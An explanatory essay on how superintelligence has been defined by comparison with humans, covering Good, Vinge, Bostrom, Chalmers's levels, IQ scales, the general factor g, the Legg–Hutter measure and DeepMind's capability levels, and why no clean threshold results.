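# Defining superintelligence by comparison with human intelligence, and why the comparison gives no clean threshold

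## What "smarter than humans" has been taken to mean

Superintelligence means intelligence well above the human level across nearly all kinds of mental work. The word mostly refers to a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system some way beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a human across most mental tasks. AI companies now name superintelligence as a goal. In October 2025, hundreds of scientists and public figures signed a statement calling for work on it to stop, as one signatory described in Asia Times.

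Definitions of superintelligence as "greater than human intelligence" rely on a comparison with humans. But people differ a great deal in ability, so a system can be more capable than some people and less capable than others for years. If a program beats the typical adult at mathematics but loses to most professional mathematicians, whether it has passed the human level depends on which group it is compared with. It also depends on whether mathematics alone is enough, whether the mathematicians may use computers, and whether they are today's mathematicians or those of 2060, whose schooling, tools and possibly genes will be different.

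"Greater than biological intelligence" is no more precise. The phrase covers human brains that biotechnology may one day enhance and, read literally, animals such as whales. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) mentioned an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human brain and added, presumably as a joke, that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent.

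### The definitions since 1965

The same essay contains the definition that later writers keep quoting. Good, a statistician, drafted the essay in 1963 and revised it in 1964. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". This puts the threshold (the level of performance at which a system counts as having surpassed humans) at the very top of the human range. Good had in mind someone like the economist John Maynard Keynes. He took an estimate of Keynes's worth to the world, at least 100,000 million pounds, and suggested valuing the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much.

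Good set the bar this high because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. A machine that outdoes everybody at all such activities can design better machines than anybody can, and those machines can design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". A machine that matched only the average person would not obviously start one, since the average person does not design computers. Still, he thought the two machines were close in engineering terms. If anyone could build a machine of ordinary intellectual attainments, he thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one.

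Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote of "greater than human intelligence" without specifying which humans were the standard. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described four ways to reach it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. In his usage, an enhanced person could therefore count as superhuman, though another writer might include that person in the human standard. He also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that would differ in quality, and asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight.

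Enthusiasts had been promising smarter-than-human machines within thirty years for thirty years, so Vernor Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He was less careful about the threshold and did not specify which human the machines had to surpass. Most of that period has now passed, and anyone who wants to score the forecast has to choose a human for the comparison first.

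The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined "superintelligence" several times. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. The intellect could be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, but not a company or the scientific community. He granted that such organisations can do things no individual can, but said that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He did not discuss in that paper whether a superintelligence must outperform organisations as well as individuals. In *FAQ*, an August 1998 online post, Bostrom (1998) changed "much smarter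 than" to "greatly outperforms" and allowed a human brain with extra circuitry to qualify. In *Superintelligence*, a short answer to a magazine-style question about what will change everything, Bostrom (2009) used "vastly outperforms".

His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, contains the definition that most people now quote, an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance "of humans". It no longer mentions the best brains. Perhaps he intended no change in meaning, since if the margin is big enough, it hardly matters whether it is measured from the average person or the best one. But the margin would have to be big compared with the range of human ability, from weak to outstanding performers, and none of the four adverbs comes with a number.

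Recent definitions vary at least as much. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), written for Microsoft's AI division, defines AGI as the point where an AI can match human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as far beyond that, without specifying which human is the standard. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, does specify one. He describes a system that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" and has internet access and the other interfaces of a person working remotely. The signatory in Asia Times wrote of systems that outperform "all humans", which could mean each human individually or all humans working together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses large groups of experts as the standard.

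OpenAI defined superintelligence in a policy paper in April 2026. According to the news site The Decoder, the definition covers AI systems that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. Goldman (2026), in a *Fortune* article about the same paper, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal*, described superintelligence as the point at which AI systems can outperform the smartest humans. This version sets a noticeably lower threshold because it doesn't mention humans having help from AI.

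The fullest treatment is *The Singularity*, in which the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reconstructs Good's argument. He needed three separate levels of intelligence to do so, and each has its own row in the table.

| Year | Author | Wording | Humans to beat | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good | "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" | the cleverest individual | "far" |
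| 1993 | Vinge | "greater than human intelligence" | unstated | unstated |
| 1998 | Bostrom | "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" | the best individuals | "much" |
| 2010 | Chalmers, AI | "at least as intelligent as an average human" | the average person | none (a tie is enough) |
| 2010 | Chalmers, AI+ | "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" | the top individual | any |
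| 2010 | Chalmers, AI++ | superintelligence, "AI of far greater than human level" | the top individual | as large as the gap from that person down to a mouse |
| 2014 | Bostrom, in his book | "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" | unstated | "greatly" |
| 2026 | OpenAI, as reported by The Decoder | (paraphrase) outperforms the smartest humans, even with AI help | the smartest people plus their AI tools | any |

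### Chalmers's three levels

Chalmers set out the intelligence explosion as an argument with numbered premises, which required him to distinguish levels of intelligence that less careful writers conflate. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. AI starts at the level of the average person and AI+ starts above the most intelligent person, so the upper half of the human range lies between the two thresholds.

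The levels also help distinguish what old predictions were about. Chalmers mentions four: Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky a singularity by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil human-level AI by 2030. Kurzweil's prediction concerns something like AI, Good's concerns AI+ with an unspecified amount on top, and Vinge's could be either, depending on which human is used for comparison. Someone could therefore consistently believe that Kurzweil was right about 2030 and that Good's machine was a century away.

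The same mismatch appears between supporters and critics. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become "orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human", whereas AI++ is defined by its distance above the most intelligent human. The two claims may well be either both true or both false, but that needs an argument.

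AI++ has a further difficulty, which a little algebra brings out. Write $a$ for the intelligence of the average human, $h$ for that of the most intelligent human, $m$ for a mouse's and $x$ for the system's. Then

- AI requires $x \ge a$;
- AI+ requires $x > h$;
- AI++ requires $x - h \ge h - m$, or in other words $x \ge 2h - m$.

AI and AI+ require only a ranking of minds by intelligence, which stays the same however the scale is stretched. AI++ also requires distances between minds, and stretching the scale changes those. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the best human scores 1,000. AI++ must be as far above the best human as the best human is above the mouse, so its threshold is 1,999. If another researcher reports the same scores as base-10 logarithms, as scientists do with earthquakes and sound, the mouse scores 0, the best human scores 3, and the threshold is 6, or 1,000,000 on the original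 scale. Both researchers rank every mind identically and apply Chalmers's definition correctly, but their thresholds differ by a factor of about 500.

Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, "perhaps a logarithmic" one, so he restricts himself to measures that fit our intuitive judgements well enough. He also considers requiring AI++ to have a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times, but this helps only if multiples of intelligence are meaningful. "Far", "much", "greatly" and "orders of magnitude" likewise require a scale on which distances or ratios are meaningful, and the best-known scale of human intelligence does not meet that requirement.

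### What an IQ score is

An IQ score is a rank turned into a number. The test's makers give it to a large sample of people and put those of the same age in order of their results. A person's percentile is the share of that age group whom he or she outscores. The makers then look up where this rank would fall on a bell curve, the normal distribution of statistics, with the average set at 100. The unit along the curve is the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread around an average, and by convention one SD is worth 15 points:

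$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15z$$

where $z$ is the number of SDs above or below the average that belongs to the person's rank. Someone at the 90th percentile has a $z$ of about 1.28, and 15 times 1.28 is a little over 19, so the score is 119.

| Percentile | Share of people who score higher | SDs above average | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1 in 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 90th | 1 in 10 | 1.28 | about 119 |
| 99th | 1 in 100 | 2.33 | about 135 |
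| 99.9th | 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | about 146 |

From the 90th percentile on, each row is ten times as rare as the one above, but the steps between rows shrink from 16 points to 11. This pattern comes from the shape of the bell curve and doesn't show how much more the rarer person can do.

An IQ of 140 therefore means that the person outscores about 99.6 percent of people of the same age, or all but one in 260. It does not mean "40 percent more" intelligence than an IQ of 100, because the average of 100 and the SD of 15 are conventions. On a scale with an average of 500 and an SD of 100, which some school and college tests have used, the same person would score 767, or 53 percent above average. Neither percentage is meaningful. The misreading comes from early tests, which were scored differently from modern ones. Testers divided a child's "mental age" by the child's real age and multiplied by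 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical fourteen-year-old got 140, and the ratio had some meaning.

A threshold of "IQ 140" is also incomplete without an age group. An eight-year-old with an IQ of 140 is far ahead of other eight-year-olds but may still solve fewer problems than an average adult.

A ranking of people is enough to apply some of the definitions in the first table. Imagine a system that does every mental task exactly as well as an adult at the 99th percentile, with an IQ of 135. It is AI in Chalmers's terms but not AI+, and it doesn't meet Good's 1965 definition or Bostrom's 1998 definition, because one adult in a hundred still does better, or about 60 million of the world's roughly 6 billion adults. Vinge's phrase is loose enough to include or exclude it. Under Bostrom's 2014 wording, the answer depends on whether 35 points above average counts as "greatly", which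 can't be determined from IQ points because they are only another way of expressing rank.

The IQ scale stops working above the best humans. The formula can produce an IQ of 200, but that score corresponds to a rank of about one in 76 billion, and only about 8 billion people are alive, so no one could find it by ranking living people. A claim that a machine has an IQ of 300 extends the bell curve into a region where there is nobody to rank, so it can't establish the margin over humans that the definitions of superintelligence require.

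### Six choices in every definition

Anyone using "smarter than humans" in a forecast, a study or a law has to decide six things. The definitions above settle some of them, usually implicitly.

1. The tasks. Good took all intellectual activities and Bostrom "practically every field"; Amodei is content with most relevant fields, and gives biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing as examples.
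2. The comparison group, meaning the people, or groups of people, whose performance sets the threshold. The candidates so far are the average person, a Nobel Prize winner, the single most intelligent human, and large groups of experts.
3. The margin, or how far above the comparison group the system must be. A bare win is enough for AI+, while AI++ needs the distance between a person and a mouse.
4. The aids that the humans may use. Vinge thought in 1993 that someone with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence, so with aids allowed, such tests had no room left at the top more than thirty years ago.
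5. The date at which the humans' abilities count. Chalmers stipulates "current human standards"; most of the others give no date.
6. The way of measuring both sides, whether by written test, by head-to-head contest, by real work completed or by the verdict of judges. Not one definition in the first table includes a method.

A decision on one of these can affect another. OpenAI's definition compares a system with people who have AI help, so the date of the comparison matters too. That help improves whenever a better model comes out, so unless the definition fixes a date, its threshold rises as AI improves. A system that beat the smartest AI-assisted people of April 2026 might lose to the same people a year later.

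## Choosing what is compared: one scale or many tasks

Anyone who compares a machine with humans must first say what they are comparing. The simplest answer is "intelligence", a single quantity that every person and machine has to some degree. This answer works better for people than its critics sometimes admit, but much worse for machines. A definition that instead uses "virtually all" tasks needs a rule for combining results across those tasks.

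### Why one number works fairly well for people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single quantity, the general factor or g, lies behind this pattern. Researchers usually estimate g with the weighted sum of test scores that varies most from person to person. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), this sum typically captures 40 to 60 percent of all the variation in scores.

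The share depends on how strongly the tests correlate. A correlation is 0 when two scores are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step. If there are $k$ tests and every pair correlates at $r$, the general factor captures

$$\frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

of the variation. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, that is 5.5 out of 10, or 55 percent. With no correlation it would be 10 percent, which is one test's worth.

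A correlation of 0.5 allows many exceptions. For people who score 130 on one test, two SDs above average, the best guess for their score on another test is only 115, and if scores follow a bell curve, about one in eight of them scores below 100 on it. Ranking people by a single number is therefore crude, but it has some basis, because g is more than a product of how one test was designed. Krakauer cites research in which estimates of g from separately constructed sets of tests correlated above 0.95, and other work linking g to job performance, education and health.

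Psychologists disagree about why the correlations exist. Some think g is a real cause, such as the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. Others think that each test draws on many small mental processes, some of which any two tests share, or that abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. In both of these alternatives, g is a useful summary of the correlations but doesn't cause them. All of these explanations are about human brains and childhoods, so none gives a reason to expect the same correlations in a machine.

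### Why the pattern need not carry over to machines

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, the standard example, played chess at the level of the world champion and could do nothing else. Today's language models are a harder case because they do many things, and studies have found a general factor among them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks (standard test sets for AI) and found one factor that captured 75 percent of the variation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a figure of 65.6 percent from an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac. Krakauer got 90 percent from 19 models and five benchmarks. All three figures are higher than the typical human one.

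Part of the reason is that newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate across a sample that spans several years. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, his figure fell from 90 percent to 77. The models also learn from overlapping data, and companies tune them for well-known benchmarks, whereas a random sample of people would not have been coached for the tests. Krakauer thinks the factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 percent of the variation among models released in the year to March 2024, but 64 percent among those released after companies began training models to reason at length. The later group contained only four models, which he accepts is too few to confirm anything.

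Even a perfect general factor among machines would not place machines and people on a single scale. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on a test of factual knowledge and 10, 20 and 30 on a test of remembering last week's conversation. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor captures all the variation among the models. If the typical adult scores 50 on the knowledge test and 95 on the memory test, every model is above the typical adult on knowledge and far below on memory. The correlation depends only on how the models' scores compare with each other, so human scores do not affect it.

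A system that is far above humans on some tasks and below them on others has what AI researchers often call a "jagged" ability profile. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues found this pattern in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which adapted human psychological tests to AI systems in ten domains. The systems did well in domains that depend on knowledge but had critical deficits elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. The researchers still combined the domains into one AGI score, which was 27 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 57 percent for its later GPT-5. These scores are useful for showing progress, but someone who sees only the 57 percent can't tell whether the system is mediocre in every domain or excellent in half of them and very poor in the rest.

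### The argument against putting minds on a line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think the single scale is a mistake. They distinguish "familiar" intelligence, which resembles ours, from "strange" intelligence, which combines superhuman abilities with errors few humans would make. They expect AI to stay strange. A strange system may never go through a stage of resembling a person overall, so anyone waiting for that stage as a warning could fail to notice superintelligence when it arrives.

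Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main argument is that there is no correct way to sort and weight the tasks used to measure intelligence. They take intelligence to be the capacity to achieve goals in various environments by using information. There are very many possible goals and environments, and a mind may cope well with some and badly with others. To give it one score, somebody has to sort the tasks into types, decide how much each type counts and add up the results. If one such model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible model will give a very different figure.

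Even with only two tasks, whether a system outscores a person overall can depend entirely on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose a system scores 90 on mathematics and 30 on reading social situations, while a person scores 60 on both. With equal weights, they tie at 60. If mathematics counts for 60 percent, the system wins by 66 to 60, and if social situations count for 60 percent, the person wins by 60 to 54.

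The argument has less force when one side is ahead on everything. If the system scored 90 and 70, it would beat the person under every set of positive weights, so nobody would need to defend a particular set. The objection is therefore to ranking minds whose strengths differ. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect those differences to persist, because humans will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. That prediction about technology could turn out false even if they are right about weights.

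They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people. This claim looks weak, because it is hard to reconcile with the positive correlations that researchers have found since Spearman. Their argument about machines doesn't depend on it, since they also say that even if IQ tests track some wider ability in humans, the link has been shown in only one species.

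They conclude that a bizarre mistake does not prove that an AI system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions prove that humans lack it. Nor does a brilliant result on an IQ test prove that a system has it.

### Whether superintelligence needs a single scale

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superintelligence, has a short reply to this kind of objection. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?* accepts that it is not, that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, and that progress can hit bottlenecks. But it argues that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a simple quantity either, and that machines with limitations of their own could pull ahead of humans in the same way.

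This seems right up to a point. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, but the human lead over other animals in science, technology and planning is so wide that every weighting of abilities most people would take seriously puts people ahead.

But the example works because the gap is enormous. A forecaster deciding whether machines passed the human level in 2027 or in 2031 will be looking at machines that are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, so the weight given to each task will matter. Both sides could therefore accept that intelligence has many dimensions and that a machine could far surpass humans. They differ on how likely that is. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a system with outstanding strengths and significant weaknesses is much more likely than one that beats us at virtually everything.

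### Chalmers's G and H

Chalmers saw the difficulty in 2010 and rebuilt his argument for an intelligence explosion without the word "intelligence". In its place he put two specific capacities, G and H. (His G is any capacity that fits the description below, and is not Spearman's g.)

G is a capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more again. Chalmers suggests programming ability as a candidate for G. H is a capacity that people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, and it has to be linked to G so that a large enough rise in G always produces a rise in H. If humans can build a system with more G than they have, and nothing stops the process, G will grow with each generation of systems and H will rise too.

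If each system has 10 percent more G than its maker, a hundredfold increase in G takes 49 generations, or seven if each has twice as much as its maker. H may grow more slowly than G. If a hundredfold increase in H requires a thousandfold increase in G, it takes 73 generations at 10 percent per generation.

The argument now depends on the link between G and H. Chalmers lists capacities that we might hope or dread to see grow explosively, including the capacity to do science, to create weapons, to bring about world peace and to be happy. He finds the link more plausible for science than for happiness, and he doubts that correlations found in humans will automatically hold in artificial systems. He then weakens the requirement in two ways. The link has to hold only within one type of system that somebody can build, and G has to go along only with the ability to create systems that have H, not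 with H itself. For example, a superb designer who is miserable might still be able to design happy systems.

G and H can be specific capacities, which makes it easier to set a threshold. A study of whether AI will speed up AI research can set its threshold in programming ability and leave out wisdom and social skill. But the argument still relies on a comparison with humans. It starts when a system has more G than "we" have, and Chalmers doesn't say whether "we" are typical programmers, the best one alive or a whole company. "Proportionately more" also requires a scale with meaningful ratios. Programming ability has no obvious one, though the time needed to finish a standard piece of work might serve.

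### The Legg–Hutter score

It is also possible to go the opposite way and count every task there is. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition, on which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

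The symbols mean the following.

- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be a program, a person or anything else that receives information and chooses actions.
- $\mu$ is an environment, in effect a task. It determines what the agent observes and how much reward it gets after each action.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out more than 1 in total reward.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number from 0 to 1.
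- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it (its Kolmogorov complexity).
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of its weighted rewards over all environments.

Suppose that only three environments exist, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1,024. Agent A scores 0.9 in each of the two simpler environments and 0 in the complex one, for a weighted total of 0.281. Agent B scores 0.8 in each of the simpler ones and a perfect 1 in the complex one, for a total of 0.251. A ranks higher because B's perfect score in the complex environment adds less than 0.001 to its total. Deep Blue does very badly for the same reason, since chess is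 a fairly complex environment and the machine fails in nearly all the simpler ones.

Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because an agent that has seen only part of its surroundings must guess the rest, and they consider it intelligent to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests reward the same preference. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should continue with 10, although $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next.

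Unlike the usual definitions, the formula gives a continuum of intelligence that doesn't refer to humans. No agent can score higher than AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given what it has observed and how simple each possible explanation is.

Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out $K$ for every environment. Legg and Hutter therefore called their formula a definition and not a practical test, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes it as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Nobody knows how humans would score either. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in extremely simple environments, but wondered whether some learning algorithms might be close behind them overall, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

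*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises two further problems. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. The score also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter had already argued that switching between reasonable reference machines changes complexity by at most a small constant. But that constant is in an exponent, so if a switch shortens one environment's description by 10 bits and leaves another's unchanged, their relative weight changes by a factor of 1,024. The choice of programming language therefore raises the same problem as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y.

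The continuum also has no mark at which "super" begins. Genewein and colleagues, whose team includes both Legg and Hutter, cite the continuum as a reason not to draw sharp boundaries. They need only that a superintelligence scores much higher than an AGI. When they set concrete levels, they again compare AI with people, placing AGI at the median human and requiring superintelligence to beat their groups of experts on "virtually all" tasks. They also mention limiting the formula to tasks of current or future human interest. That would bring it closer to what most people mean by intelligence, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, and someone would have to decide what interests humans.

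### Measuring how fast a system learns

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, propose giving up human-level tests. They argue that humans are specialists who mistake themselves for generalists because they can't see their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever. They say he is bad at chess by the standard of an ordinary chess program and good only in comparison with other humans.

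They would therefore judge a system by how quickly it acquires new skills. They argue that a list of skills a system must already have would never end, whereas one can measure learning time. The proposal also covers useful tasks that no human can do, for which there is no human score to compare with.

The definition of superhuman adaptable intelligence requires a system "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It uses humans to determine both the list of tasks and the level that the system must exceed. In chess, that level could be Carlsen's or that of an adult who barely knows the rules. The paper doesn't specify which, although its own example depends on the gap between the two.

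Comparing speed of learning doesn't remove the problem either, because the result depends on the skill level chosen as the target. Suppose system A learns to beat the average adult at chess in 1 hour and the best human in 100 hours, while system B needs 5 hours and 20 hours. A is five times as fast at reaching the average adult's level, but B is five times as fast at surpassing the best human. A system may also learn languages quickly and manual skills slowly, so its profile across tasks can be as uneven in hours as it was in scores.

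The list of tasks is also loosely defined. The paper's summary refers to "anything important that we can do", while the definition covers any task at all. A system that could never learn to juggle would fail under the definition but might pass under the summary. Tasks beyond human ability count only if they have utility, and the authors leave the meaning of "utility" to others. The proposal is still useful because it addresses a question that most definitions ignore. A threshold should state whether the system must already have a skill or may have time to learn it, and if so how long.

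### Three ways to judge an uneven profile

Most definitions of superintelligence refer to "virtually all" domains or "most relevant fields", which means counting abilities one by one rather than using a single scale or the set of all computable tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, offers a reasonable list. It divides human cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to a system and to a broad sample of adults, then reporting the percentage of those adults the system beats on each faculty.

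Suppose a system does better than every human on seven of the ten abilities, but is at the 90th percentile in learning, the 50th in metacognition, and the 20th in social cognition. Has it surpassed humans?

If beating everyone on a faculty counts as 100, the system's average percentile across the ten faculties is $(7 \times 100 + 90 + 50 + 20)/10 = 86$. A person at the 90th percentile on all ten would average 90 and rank above the system, even though the system beats that person on seven faculties and ties on an eighth. This happens because the system can't score more than 100 on a faculty, however far it is above the best human.

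Scores measured in SDs from the human average have no upper limit. Suppose the system's test scores are 5 SDs above that average on its seven strong faculties and at about 1.28, 0 and −0.84 SDs on the other three. Its average is then 3.54, while someone at the 99th percentile on everything would average only 2.33. The system is well ahead by this measure, and its developers could raise its average as high as they liked by improving a single strong faculty and leaving social cognition unchanged.

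| Rule | Result | Threshold | Has it surpassed humans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average percentile | 86 | 99 | no |
| Average distance from the human average | 3.54 SDs | 2.33 SDs (99th percentile) | yes |
| Worst ability | 20th percentile | 50th percentile | no, and it is below the typical person |
| Share of abilities on which it beats every human | 70 percent | more than half | yes |
| Share of abilities on which it beats every human | 70 percent | 90 percent | no |

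All five rows use the same profile, which fares worst under the worst-ability rule. Burnell and colleagues regard a score below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness, likely to cause trouble in at least some real situations. They treat scores at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties as evidence that a system can match almost anyone in the sample, but they still want further checks.

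Bostrom's 2014 phrase "virtually all domains of interest" sets a threshold for the share of abilities, but he put no number on it. Seven out of ten is a majority but hardly "virtually all", while nine out of ten might qualify. The share also depends on how one divides the mind into abilities. If someone splits social cognition into reading emotions, negotiating, teaching and comforting, the list grows to thirteen abilities, and the system's share drops to 54 percent if it is weak at all four. Merging its three weaker abilities into one leaves eight and raises the share to 88 percent. People may also disagree about which domains are "of interest". Someone who cares only about scientific research, for example, might drop social cognition from the list.

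The right rule depends on what the threshold is for. If a system is to replace a person in a job that needs every faculty, its weakest ability matters most, because a brilliant manager who can't read people will fail. If people can work alongside it and fill the gaps, the share of abilities in which it surpasses humans is more informative. For a law about dangerous capabilities, both rules could take effect much too late. A system that is better than every human at breaking into computers may be dangerous even if its social skills are poor, so lawmakers should set a separate threshold for that ability.

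A general threshold can also combine rules, for example by requiring a system to be above the 99th percentile on at least nine of the ten faculties and below the median on none. The imaginary system fails both requirements. If its developers raised learning and metacognition above the 99th percentile and social cognition to the 55th, it would pass, even though 45 percent of people would still be better than it in social situations.

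## Choosing which humans set the threshold

A percentile has no meaning until someone specifies the group. A system that handles social situations better than 55 percent of all adults may outperform only 5 percent of diplomats. Writers on AI have used six comparison groups, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to beat: the median adult, skilled professionals, the top one percent, the best individual, the best individual in each field, and large organised groups.

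### The median adult

Genewein and colleagues define AGI by comparison with the median adult, who outperforms half of all adults. Chalmers used a nearly identical standard, the average person, for his AI level. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller similarly defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a system that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", as quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

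The median adult comes closest to what most people mean by "human level". Researchers can also measure it more precisely than any of the others, because so many people score near the middle. A team that gives an IQ test to 2,000 randomly chosen adults will typically estimate the median to within half a point.

The median adult sets too low a threshold for specialised tasks. Most adults can't read ancient Greek, so a program that recognises one Greek word already does better than the median. Müller and Bostrom's definition, taken literally, has the same problem, since a machine could match a typical human at surgery without being able to operate safely. They presumably meant a typical surgeon, but that is a different comparison group and sets a far higher threshold.

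Some researchers choose a slightly more educated group. *A Definition of AGI* uses a "well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, because many real tasks need knowledge from schooling and adult life. This probably raises the threshold only a little. Most people who finished school still can't read ancient Greek, for example. And if a quarter of adults never finished secondary school, then even if they were the lowest-scoring quarter, the median of everyone else would be at the 62.5th percentile of all adults, an IQ of about 105.

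### Skilled professionals

For specialised tasks, it makes more sense to compare a system with people who can do them. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind do this in the scale they present in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). A system can reach a level on this scale in one narrow field or across a wide range of tasks.

| Level | Performance required | Example in a single field |
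|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | better than 100 percent of humans | the chess program Stockfish |

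"Levels of AGI" calls a general system at level 5 artificial superintelligence. To be rated general, a system must reach the required performance on most tasks. According to the paper, the necessary share is likely to be very high but probably below 100 percent, though it gives no figure.

An employer who considers buying an AI system usually compares it with a trained worker rather than a random person, so skilled adults are a good comparison group for forecasts about jobs. Morris and colleagues expect job losses to become a serious risk around the Expert level, as machines become able to replace workers in more industries. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition Morris and colleagues place one level higher, at Exceptional.

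But "skilled adults" is itself a choice. Morris and colleagues explain that they would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Fluency is a fairly natural line to draw, but many other skills have no such line.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 400 know the rules of chess and 16 belong to the chess club. A program loses only to the eight best players, all club members. It beats 99.2 percent of the adults, 98 percent of those who know the rules and 50 percent of the club. On the scale above, the program is Exceptional, Expert or Competent, depending on who counts as a skilled chess player. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of AGI definitions, makes the related complaint that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification and that nobody has set a procedure for revising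 the levels or the choice of tests.

The skilled group also changes from task to task. The adults who set the threshold for surgery are mostly different people from those who set it for chess or tax law, so a system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks is far more versatile than a typical professional. Genewein and colleagues seem to overlook this when they equate their median-human AGI with the Competent level. The two standards are close for everyday tasks such as holding a conversation, but far apart for reading ancient Greek, which the median skilled adult can do and the median human can't do at all.

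### The top one percent

The 99th percentile is a compromise between a threshold that matters and one that researchers can measure. A system above it outperforms nearly everybody, but researchers can still find people at that level to test, since the top one percent includes about 60 million adults and a random sample of 2,000 should contain about 20 of them. Morris and colleagues set their Exceptional level at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile of their broader sample.

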